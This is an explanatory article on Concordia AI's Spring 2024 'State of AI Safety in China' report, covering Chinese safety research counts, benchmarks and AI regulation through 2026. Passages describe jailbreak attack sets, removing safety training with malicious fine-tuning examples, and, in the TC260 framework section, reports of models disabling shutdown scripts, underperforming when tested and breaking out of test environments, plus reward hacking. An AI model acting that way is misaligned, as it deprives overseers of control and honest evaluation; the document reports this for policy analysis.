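# Concordia AI's "State of AI Safety in China" Spring 2024 report

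## What is the Spring 2024 report, and what does it mean by AI safety?

The Spring 2024 report surveys what Chinese scientists, officials and companies were doing about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, published it on 14 May 2024 as a 107-slide deck. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse cover technical research, diplomacy, domestic policy, company practice, expert opinion and, briefly, polls. They use "AI safety" to mean the effort to prevent broad harm from AI systems, whether through accident or misuse.

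The slides update a first edition of about 160 pages, which Concordia AI released on 23 October 2023, just over a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Zhou, Ng and Tse mostly describe what changed in the seven months after that release, so readers who want details of the earlier regulations need the first edition.

Concordia AI started the series because people outside China knew little about Chinese work on AI risk, and some assumed there was none. In Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), released five days before the new edition, Ng recalled that after ChatGPT launched, some influential people treated AI development as a zero-sum contest between China and the West. They argued that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them. The report is largely a response to those arguments.

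Tse handed the first edition to other guests at the Bletchley summit. Concordia AI also briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Politico covered it, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, recommended it in his newsletter ChinAI. This account comes from Concordia AI itself, and it shows that the report reached people who already worked on AI policy. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) also covered the report, including its unwelcome findings, such as that the Chinese state had not yet made a major investment in safety research.

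The new edition's findings were encouraging on science and diplomacy, but less so on domestic policy. Chinese researchers had released nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced systems in the previous six months, and 11 research groups had written a substantial portion of them. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement, and had agreed to official talks on AI with the United States. But China's top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety or security, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", and industry associations worked mainly on the content and data of models.

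### What counts as frontier AI

Zhou, Ng and Tse cover only frontier AI, which they say was also the focus of the Bletchley summit. They define frontier AI using a grid with generality on one axis and potential harm on the other.

| | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| More potential harm (inside the scope) | Systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Highly capable general-purpose models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and anything more advanced |
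| Less potential harm (outside the scope) | Low-risk systems: AlphaGo, AlphaFold | Sub-frontier models: GPT-3 |

AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and its successor, GPT-3.5, powered the first ChatGPT. Llama 2 is a model from Meta that anyone can download.

The grid is based on judgement rather than a measured threshold, and some of its placements are debatable. For example, it excludes a program that predicts protein structures but includes closely related systems in bioengineering. The lower limit for general systems is also generous. GPT-4 had been on the market for over a year by May 2024, so "frontier" here includes systems well below the strongest of the day. This affects the count of papers, because a university laboratory could contribute to "frontier" safety research by experimenting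 on Llama 2.

Much of the work in this scope concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour fit human intentions and values. Zhou, Ng and Tse define alignment more loosely when they sort papers, so that it includes "making AI's actions beneficial to society". Many of the expert warnings they collect concern loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

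### One word for safety and security

The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, is broader than the English one because its last two characters, *anquan*, mean both safety and security. A policy document that calls for AI *anquan* may refer to either. Zhou, Ng and Tse define safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, and security as protection of the systems themselves from attack. When it is unclear which meaning a Chinese text intends, they write "AI safety/security". Ding still used this translation in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, for the title of a research report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institution under the industry ministry.

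The Spring 2024 report distinguishes AI safety from AI security and leaves out most security topics, including the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, data security, and the physical security of developers' sites. It also leaves out lethal autonomous weapons, to keep to non-military risks. It keeps topics that belong to both safety and security: the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for developing biological and chemical weapons, and robustness, which is a model's ability to withstand inputs that an attacker has designed to make it misbehave.

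This exclusion keeps the survey manageable, but it means readers cannot learn from the Spring 2024 report how well Chinese developers guarded their models. Someone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can also remove its safeguards easily. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter issue from autumn 2023, describes an experiment in which researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara undid the safety training of several openly available models with 100 malicious examples and one hour of computing on a graphics processor. The same issue covers the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, where leading Chinese and Western scientists asked governments to require outside audits of information security as well as model safety.

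### The objection about political content

A harder problem is that the Chinese authorities use *anquan* to cover content security as well as protection from accidents and hackers. Their rules for generative AI are largely about keeping forbidden material, including political material, out of a model's training data and answers. If a company's "AI safety" team works on stopping a chatbot from talking about Taiwan, it would be a mistake to count that team as evidence of concern about dangerous AI.

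Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, made this case in 2025. He relies mainly on a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March of that year. The standards list 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. A body that played a key part in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions. Advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power in these questions, and the democratisation of Taiwan as "undermining national unity". No company may legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model with the regulator and met these standards.

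Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots a handful of questions. When asked in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, the models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's own efforts. Alibaba's model named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Colville accessed the DeepSeek model through an outside provider, which suggests that the restriction was in the model itself rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's website. This small test is enough to show that political training affects the models' answers, but it doesn't show how much effort the same companies put into other risks.

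Seventeen Chinese companies signed a voluntary AI safety pledge in December 2024, and ten of them had contributed to the standards. Colville infers that the pledge, too, probably puts political security first. This may be right, but it is less certain than Colville's earlier conclusion, because a company has little choice about working with its regulator on compulsory rules and may still mean what it signs about catastrophic risk.

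Colville's essay does not mention Concordia AI. It criticizes Western writers who see Chinese and foreign ideas of safety converging, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) argued that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained bound up with geopolitical competition. Zhou, Ng and Tse take the same side as these writers in the Spring 2024 report, which found "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". Chinese officials have continued to provide evidence for Colville's argument. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) reported that an essay by China's minister of state security listed threats to the political regime among the six main risks of AI.

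The Spring 2024 report distinguishes frontier AI safety from content control and data security, so confusion between them affects it less than one might expect. In October 2023, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drafted security requirements for generative AI. The draft listed 31 items in five categories, the first of which was "content that violates socialist core values". Concordia AI told its subscribers then that the draft dealt with content control, discrimination and privacy rather than frontier safety, and the report says the same of the final version. It also says that industry associations focus on content and data security, and that an article on adversarial testing by Baidu's security team treats the subject mainly as a matter of content. The report includes such activity and labels it, but does not add it to the headline count of research papers, which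 has its own criteria.

The separation is incomplete in a few places. The report's notable papers on evaluating models include FLAMES, a set of test questions from Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers ordinary harmlessness and also Chinese values such as harmony. FLAMES belongs there if alignment is defined as benefit to society, but that definition is a problem because the Communist Party also has a view of what benefits society. The report's wording is also too mild. In summarising the TC260 standard, Zhou, Ng and Tse explain content security in terms of where training data comes from, what is in it and what the model generates, but they leave out the socialist core values that Concordia AI had named in its newsletter half a year earlier. A foreign reader could finish the slides thinking that content security means something like moderating abuse.

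There is also a case for treating the content rules as safety policy. Ding told Sixth Tone that work on security could be a building block for handling the risks of more advanced systems, citing China's algorithm registry as an example. Zhou, Ng and Tse agree that a regulator that already makes companies test their models before release can add new questions to the test. This was a hope in spring 2024, when the TC260 standard mentioned deception, self-replication and weapons as long-term risks but set no concrete measures against them. By September 2026 it looked more realistic, judging by an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, with the headline that China's AI regulator "flags loss-of-control" and biological risks.

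### Who wrote it, and from what position

Tse founded and runs Concordia AI. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a contributor's biography, lists an earlier career as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and an affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with British roots. Ng was on the writing team of the international scientific report on advanced AI safety chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both belong to the international community that worries about frontier AI, and they assess China using that community's categories. The report's scope follows that of the British summit, and its scheme for sorting papers draws on the work of the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. This makes Chinese work easy to compare with foreign work, but it may undervalue Chinese research done under other headings.

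In a slide on conflicts of interest, Zhou, Ng and Tse state that Concordia AI is independent and that no government or political group funds it. They disclose consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but say none of this business was related to the report. On the slide, they do not name the clients, give the amounts or say who pays for the rest of the organisation's work, so readers cannot tell whether any of the developers in the chapter on company practice was a client.

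Some ties that do not involve fees are easier to trace. Concordia AI serves as deputy chief expert of the safety governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association that four central government departments oversee. Zhou, Ng and Tse single out the alliance's safety committee as the most active on frontier safety among its bodies. They do mention Concordia AI's role, but 28 slides later, in a list of the organisation's achievements. (They also point out that the committee's own safety benchmark leans towards content and data security, which is hardly flattery.)

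Co-authorship is another such tie, and the conflicts slide does not cover it. Tse and Ng co-wrote a long survey of alignment research in October 2023, as Concordia AI told its subscribers at the time. Their co-authors included Yang Yaodong, who directs the alignment laboratory PAIR at Peking University, and the senior scientists Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun. In the Spring 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse assess the quality of 11 key research groups, one of which includes Yang's laboratory. They also use Gao and Zhu as their two examples of experts who warned party and political audiences about advanced AI.

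Close ties like these are not scandalous in a small field, and they make the report useful. Few foreign analysts could have identified which of an industry alliance's committees mattered, or compiled a list of relevant papers with help from people who know the laboratories. Zhou, Ng and Tse also published their databases of papers and research groups, so sceptical readers can check the entries.

Any bias in the report is most likely to be in what it emphasises. Promoting international cooperation is one of Concordia AI's three areas of work, and that work would have little purpose if the report found that China was indifferent to AI risk. An organisation in Beijing that advises on policy also has reasons to be tactful about censorship, which may be why the report doesn't explain the political side of content security. But the slides also contain plenty that Chinese companies would have disliked.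 Zhou, Ng and Tse call a claim by the financial technology company Ant Group about its ethics staff "difficult to verify", and they conclude that three developers with new models had apparently taken little action on frontier safety.

Concordia AI has since begun regularly explaining China to American developers. It published a new edition of the survey in July 2026. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Maxwell (2026) writes in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a Concordia AI delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October. Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies and scientists took the risks, and whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did.

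## How much frontier AI safety research did the report find, and how good was it?

Concordia AI's best evidence in 2024 that Chinese scientists took the risks of advanced AI seriously was a count of their papers. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse report nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from an average of 6 over the seven months before that. The slides give no total, but these averages imply roughly 130 papers, about 42 from the earlier period and just under 90 from the later one.

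### What Concordia AI counted

Concordia AI counted papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024 that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It included only work on frontier models, which mainly meant large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. The total measures the amount of research rather than its quality, because a preprint counted as much as a paper at a leading conference.

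Zhou, Ng and Tse left out work on smaller models to keep the dataset clearly defined, and they acknowledge that this excluded many relevant papers. The choice is sensible, because researchers were attacking small image classifiers long before ChatGPT, often with no thought of catastrophic risk, and Concordia AI would have had to guess the motive behind each paper. But the rule also affects the trend. If a team that has always studied adversarial attacks switches from a small model to Llama 2, its next paper is counted even though its research question hasn't changed. Many machine learning teams made that switch in 2023, so part of the rise from 6 to 15 probably comes from teams changing which models they used.

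Concordia AI sorted the papers into four research directions: alignment (loosely defined), robustness, systemic safety and monitoring. Systemic safety covers wider risks involving AI, including cyberattacks, deepfakes and the misuse of scientific models. Monitoring includes evaluations, which are tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, which is research to explain what happens inside a model. Alignment was the most popular direction.

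Interpretability made up a much smaller share than the other directions, partly because of the admission rule. Zhou, Ng and Tse note that much of this research uses models too small to qualify, though small models are a reasonable place to start. The low share therefore shows that few Chinese researchers were doing interpretability on large models, but not how many were doing it overall. One paper that qualified came from Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab and used a linear method to read "belief statuses" from a language model's internal activity.

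### Why the list of groups got shorter

To find out who produced the papers, Concordia AI recorded each paper's last two or three authors. These "anchor" authors are usually the senior researchers who guided the project. A key research group is one with at least one researcher who was an anchor author of three or more papers in the dataset.

Concordia AI's list had 13 groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, although monthly output had more than doubled. The drop is not evidence of decline, because Concordia AI had set a much higher bar for inclusion. It removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023 and merged two Tsinghua University groups because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both. It then added four groups: ByteDance's Responsible AI team and laboratories at Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua.

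Most of the groups were at universities, primarily in Beijing and Shanghai. Concordia AI later said the May list included two private company labs, which appear to be ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft is American, and according to a footnote in the slides, researchers based in the United States did ByteDance's relevant work. If those are the two labs, no Chinese-owned company had a qualifying safety team inside China in spring 2024.

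### The evidence for quality

Zhou, Ng and Tse conclude that the leading groups are "likely producing high-quality work". They base this on the anchor authors' careers, which they checked for two honours. One was a self-reported best-paper award or nomination at any of nine top machine learning conferences. The other was a ranking among the top 2% of scientists in a field, according to a citation index compiled by Stanford University researchers. Eight of the 11 groups had an anchor author with at least one of these honours. Six groups had a best-paper honour and seven had a ranked scientist, so five had both.

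It is hard to judge the quality of the safety research from these honours. The report used an edition of the index that ends with 2022, and its dataset begins in April 2023, so the rankings cannot include citations to any paper in the dataset. The awards could be for any kind of machine learning. A whole group also qualifies if one of its researchers has been honoured, which favours large institutions. Zhou, Ng and Tse call the measures "incomplete and lagging", though standard in the field, and encourage readers to read the papers and judge for themselves.

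The bigger problem is the lack of a baseline. A professor who runs a productive laboratory at Tsinghua or Peking University may well have one of these honours whatever the laboratory studies, so eight out of 11 might be ordinary for Chinese AI research. Zhou, Ng and Tse also don't compare the number of frontier safety papers with output in the United States, Britain or anywhere else, or with the total number of Chinese AI papers. Their figures show that Chinese work on frontier safety grew from a low starting point, but not whether China was catching up with other countries or whether safety was taking a larger share of Chinese AI research.

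### What the papers did

The papers themselves are a better guide to quality. One of the most thorough presents SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese bodies that resemble other countries' AI safety institutes, describes the laboratory as government-backed and says safety is not its stated focus.

*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains about 21,000 harmful questions in 66 categories, with at least 200 in each. The researchers took some questions from earlier benchmarks and generated others with a version of GPT-3.5 retrained on about 500 harmful exchanges, because the normal version tended to refuse. They trained a smaller language model to mark each answer as safe or unsafe.

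Most models gave safe answers to most of these plain questions, so Li and colleagues also built a harder set. They picked about 4,000 questions that the models often failed to refuse and rewrote them using various known attack methods. This produced about 240,000 versions, and they kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers from the most models.

| Model (developer) | Safe answers, plain questions | Safe answers, attack questions |
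|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 99.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 93.5% | 80.3% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 96.2% | 66.2% |
| InternLM2 20B (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 98.2% | 29.8% |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 88.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI) | 76.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 72B (Alibaba) | 94.4% | 6.9% |

The Chinese models did about as well as the American ones on plain questions, then mostly failed under attack. Google's model and the French company Mistral AI's also did badly, so the weakness was not specific to Chinese models. The scores in the last column are useful for comparing models, but they overstate how often an ordinary attack would work because Li and colleagues chose the questions that the most models had already failed.

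SALAD-Bench is less focused on frontier risks than its place in the slides suggests. Zhou, Ng and Tse highlight its categories on biological and chemical harms, malware and critical infrastructure, but other categories cover adult content, defamation and risky financial practices. They also classify it as an evaluation, which they define as detecting "hazardous emergent capabilities". But the benchmark measures whether a model gives an answer that the judge considers unsafe, so a model could fail the chemistry questions without being able to help anyone make a weapon.

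Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University studied how people could supervise an AI system more capable than they are, a problem closer to the centre of frontier safety. One proposal is to have a weaker system check a stronger one. The slides credit Yang with a paper on "weak-to-strong correction", which is almost certainly *Aligner* (2024), by Ji, Chen and colleagues.

Ji and colleagues train a small model to correct the answers of another, usually larger, model. Each training example has a question *q*, an original answer *a* and a corrected answer *c*. The small model learns to produce *c* from *q* and *a* by minimising −E[log μ(*c* | *a*, *q*)], where μ is the probability it assigns to *c*. They first train it to copy answers unchanged, which improves its later corrections. The model that wrote the original answer doesn't change, so developers can train the corrector once and use it with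 many models, including those whose weights they can't access.

The researchers tested correctors of three sizes on 11 models. The middle one, with seven billion parameters, improved harmlessness by 23.8% on average and by 26.9% for GPT-4. The paper gives the same corrector's average gain in helpfulness as 68.9% in the abstract but 21.9% in the main text. Both follow from the detailed results. The higher figure is the average gain on two sets of dialogues that test empathy and reasoning, and the lower is the gain in helpfulness on two sets of safety questions. The lower figure matters more here. On one of the two sets of safety questions, the corrector made three of the 11 models slightly less helpful.

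This is useful engineering, but it is weak evidence that a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. The small model learned from corrections written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators, and then corrected answers from several models, including GPT-4. Its corrections to GPT-4's answers may therefore partly reflect GPT-4's own judgement. Harmful chatbot answers are also fairly easy to recognise, whereas the worry is about mistakes the supervisor can't see. A successor method, *Stream Aligner* (2025), corrects an answer sentence by sentence while the larger model is still writing it.

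Ji and colleagues also found that the corrector's early layers determine how much it edits. When they strengthened or weakened the relevant pattern of activity, the amount of editing changed roughly in proportion. This is interpretability research on a Llama 2 model, but the slides discuss the paper only under alignment. Sorting papers by main subject may therefore hide some interpretability work.

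ByteDance's team worked on unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge or behaviour. This takes much less computing than retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted material. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that Hendrycks directs, included one of the team's papers in a list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. That is better evidence of quality than a career award, because the Center was judging the safety work itself. But the researchers were in the United States, so the paper is weak evidence of the quality of research in China.

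OpenEval, a benchmark from Tianjin University, includes tests for power-seeking, self-awareness, "reward myopia" (roughly, preferring a quick reward to a larger one later) and cooperation with other AI systems. These traits worry people who fear losing control of AI. Zhou, Ng and Tse reasonably treat such tests as a sign that Chinese evaluators were looking beyond toxicity, bias and forbidden content. Still, a model that turns down power when asked in a test might behave differently as an agent with real tools.

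Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China produced a preprint on the misuse of AI in science, mainly in chemistry. It came with a benchmark for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to get a system to do harm. Interest in this subject continued, and Concordia AI picked out three international collaborations from 2024 on the risks of scientific agents, the safety of language models in chemistry, and the alignment of language models across a range of scientific tasks.

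Many of the other featured papers are about attacks, including backdoors in AI agents, misleading images, harmful requests rewritten as code, and jailbreaks of groups of agents.

### The count after spring 2024

Concordia AI updated its dataset to mid-December 2024 and found about 18 papers a month that year, up from about seven in 2023. The rate was steady throughout 2024, so Concordia AI suggested that interest might have "leveled off" after the surge that followed ChatGPT.

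The earlier averages also suggest that most of the growth had already happened by early 2024, before the Spring 2024 report came out. If the nine months of 2023 in the dataset averaged seven papers each and the first seven of those averaged six, then November and December had about ten each. That leaves about 17 a month for the first four months of 2024. These are rough estimates from rounded figures.

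The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024, and the number of private company laboratories among them rose from two to five. Concordia AI thought this could mean that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. Some of the increase may simply reflect the updated dataset covering about seven more months. A researcher needs three papers to qualify, so someone who had two in May could qualify by December with one more, without any change in priorities.

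According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the edition that Concordia AI released in July 2026 counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. It also listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
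|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 (average) | 13 (October 2023, looser rule) |
| November 2023 to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 (average) | 11 (May 2024) |
| 2024 | About 18 (average) | 24 (December 2024) |
| June 2025 | About 36 (single month) | No figure |
| April 2026 | 57 (single month) | 28 (July 2026) |

Researchers post many preprints around the deadlines of big conferences, so a single month can be far above or below the average for its year. Concordia AI may also have changed its rules for including papers between editions. The rise from 15 to 57 is therefore not reliable evidence that Chinese safety research nearly quadrupled. But both of the later months are at least double the 2024 average, which seasonal swings alone probably can't explain. If interest did level off in 2024, it seems to have picked up again.

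It is harder to tell how much of the new growth is specific to safety. Language models have become the standard tool of AI research, so a larger share of safety-related work now counts as research on frontier models. The number of groups with at least three papers also grew only from 24 to 28, much more slowly than the number of papers. Either the established groups were publishing a lot more, or many of the new papers came from people who had not yet published three.

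### Money for independent researchers

Paper counts are also a poor guide to how many people can make a living from safety research outside universities, companies and state-backed laboratories. Nick Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". According to EconoTimes's summary of the essay, philanthropy is limited and established full-time jobs are few. Firms that sell safety services depend on finding paying customers.

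Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under Chinese law, a foreign non-profit organisation must either register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, in which case the money has to pass through the partner's bank account. Chinese charitable donations totalled 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. But according to EconoTimes, nobody has calculated the share for AI safety, so Corvino's claim is plausible but not supported by any figure.

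The organisers of a Chinese AI safety community describe a similar shortage in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026). Published in November 2026, it is a plan to check the training tasks that outside suppliers sell to Chinese AI developers, because badly made tasks can teach a model to earn a high score without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. The organisers estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They say that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on improving capabilities, and that companies see slowing development as too costly. The organisers are seeking donations and investment, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage, but they also teach courses that employees of these companies attend, so they are in a position to know something about the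 staffing.

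## What did the report find in China's rules and inside its AI companies?

Chinese policy had advanced less than Chinese research. *The State of AI Safety in China* divides domestic policy into five layers: guidance from national leaders, binding regulation, ethics review, voluntary standards and local policy. Zhou, Ng and Tse found that leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger AI safety/security, but paid little visible attention to frontier risks. They also found no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months.

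### Guidance from national leaders

At the Two Sessions, China's main annual political gathering, the government announced an "AI+" initiative in its 2024 work report to promote uses of AI. The work report didn't mention large models, basic AI research or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities across many fields. Premier Li Qiang and the head of the state planning agency visited AI labs around the same time. In the public material on those visits, Zhou, Ng and Tse found one brief reference to safety, on a slide that the Beijing Academy of AI had prepared for Li. This public material is good evidence of what leaders wanted to be seen promoting, but it doesn't show what they discussed in private.

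Yin Hejun, the science minister, argued in an essay that "development is the greatest security" and called for equal emphasis on development and governance. Zhou, Ng and Tse conclude that Beijing doesn't see the two goals as a trade-off. They also cite the 2023 rules for generative AI. Regulators relaxed the first draft after companies objected, but the final rules still cost companies more to follow than those of most other countries.

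The finding about top leaders soon needed updating, because in July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". It did so at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic goals roughly every five years. Concordia AI points out that the official English translation used "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had used "security". The Central Committee grouped AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, and a party study guide warned against sacrificing safety for development.

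That was a much stronger signal than anything in the slides, but it did not specify which risks the oversight should cover. A government white paper on national security repeated the call in May 2025, again without naming specific types of AI risk.

### Registration before release

Since July 2023, companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public have had to register them. They had registered at least 117 generative AI products by March 2024 and 302 by the end of that year.

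The registration process is stricter than its name suggests, and Concordia AI compares it to licensing. A company first tests its model with a bank of questions about the risks listed by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Regulators then get access to the model before launch and check the results themselves. Both provincial and national internet authorities must approve the model.

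Regulators could in principle extend this system to frontier AI, as Zhou, Ng and Tse suggest, since it already gives them early access and the power to refuse a launch. But to assess dangerous abilities, they would need to test models on tasks as well as ask new questions. For example, to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers have to give it tools and a target and see how far it gets.

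The system applies only to services for the public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. Chinese legal scholars and company experts wrote in *Science* in 2025 that the country's rules exempt AI research and the open release of models, according to Concordia AI's newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #23*.

### The AI law that has not arrived

A national AI law could close that gap. China's cabinet, the State Council, announced plans for one in June 2023 and still listed it as under preparation in May 2024. By then, two groups of legal scholars had written unofficial drafts, one led by experts from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and the other by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL).

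Zhou, Ng and Tse list the safety provisions of both drafts, including tax credits for safety work, which come from the CASS draft. *AI Safety in China #13* (2024) compares the CUPL draft with the first CASS version. The CASS draft would create a national AI agency and a list of risky uses that need approval in advance. The CUPL draft has neither. Its main safety provisions are these:

- Developers must register "critical AI systems" and test them every year. These include foundation models above a "certain" scale, which the draft doesn't specify (Article 50).
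- Developers of AGI must align it with human values and report regular safety reviews to the government (Article 77).
- The law doesn't apply to free, open-source models (Article 95).

The open-source exemption would be a serious weakness in a frontier safety law, because many leading Chinese models are open and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In a May 2025 essay with He Jiaxin, Zhang suggested restricting exemptions to non-profit releases whose developers publish risk assessments and fix vulnerabilities.

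The AI law has become a lower priority. The State Council's 2025 plan no longer mentioned a draft AI law, only legislative work for AI's "healthy development". *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reports Zhang's argument that the government was choosing small, fast rules first. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI that promises better risk monitoring but puts no new duties on developers. A third group of scholars, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page draft law in April 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), another issue of the newsletter, reports that two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive law that month, one because conditions were "not ripe".

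The scholars have become more worried about extreme risks. Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS group, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend development of AI that threatens human survival. In early 2026 the group proposed that foundation model developers monitor for catastrophic loss of control, according to *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

### Ethics reviews and research grants

In 2023, China created a national system of ethics reviews for science and technology, including AI. Zhou, Ng and Tse found no policy updates since then and little information about how companies ran their reviews. These reviews matter for frontier safety because they take place before a project starts, so they can cover models that are never released to the public.

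In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies finalised ethics rules specifically for AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review projects, and some high-risk projects need a further round of expert review. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the final rules dropped the phrase. Much still depends on supporting standards, which CAICT and another state institute planned to write. Companies can do the first review of their own projects, so a lenient committee could approve risky work.

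State funding for alignment research started very small. In December 2023, the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited applications for its first projects on value alignment. Funding for the call totaled 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and two of its six research directions concerned alignment or evaluation. If the money was split evenly, those two would have received about 1 million yuan.

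A larger call in March 2024 had 11 research directions, one of them on AI safety/security. That direction covered poisoned training data, backdoors and adversarial attacks, much as it had in the previous two years. The slides put the call at 20 million yuan, which matches the 25 projects at 800,000 yuan each described in *AI Safety in China #13*. But *AI Safety in China #13* also lists six projects at 3 million yuan each, which the slides appear to leave out. The correct total for all 11 directions would then be 38 million yuan.

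### TC260 and the test for training data

In February 2024, TC260 published security requirements for generative AI. Zhou, Ng and Tse call them China's first national standard on the subject, but Concordia AI later described them as a technical document that officials were adapting into a national standard.

The document sets numerical tests. For example, developers must check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and at least 96% of those samples must comply with the content rules.

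This kind of test can detect common problems but would usually miss rare, dangerous ones. Suppose one document in 100,000 contains useful instructions for making a weapon. A random sample of 4,000 documents has about a 4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^4,000). Even if the sample included one, it would count as only one of the 160 permitted failures.

The document mentioned long-term risks, such as self-replication and weapons misuse, but set no test for them. Zhou, Ng and Tse saw growing interest in frontier safety in the standards work of the time, but *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the final national standard, which the government issued in April 2025, no longer mentioned these risks. Companies treat this nominally voluntary standard as compulsory because they must meet it to register. Since this standard is the document closest to the registration tests,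 the removal weakens the case that the tests would naturally expand to cover frontier risks.

TC260 instead put frontier risks into a separate series of frameworks. The first, in September 2024, covered loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second framework showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

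TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, is more specific. It describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems. TC260 also warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, perhaps faster than people can predict or control. The framework includes a risk-grading scheme and an appendix on managing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

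The framework isn't mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at CUPL, said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it serves as a benchmark and that regulators may follow it. TC260 now has a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI is a member, so its newsletter covers a body it belongs to.

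CAICT has moved in the same direction, but more cautiously. In November 2025 it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though it would be very severe, was unlikely to happen soon. It paid more attention to cyberattacks. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now called Z.AI), and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to *AI Safety in China #24* (2025).

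In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But its first results that year covered agents on personal devices, and the tests it announced for the first half left out much of what it had added.

### Did local policies come first?

Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, which lead China's three main AI regions, had all issued policies on AGI or large models by spring 2024. Anhui also had an AGI policy, while Zhejiang and Fujian had broader plans for AI development. All these policies mainly promote development, but Zhou, Ng and Tse also found safety measures among them, including alignment, early warning of risks, supervision before release, testing and watermarking. They suggested that these measures could foreshadow national policy, because China often tries out policies locally first.

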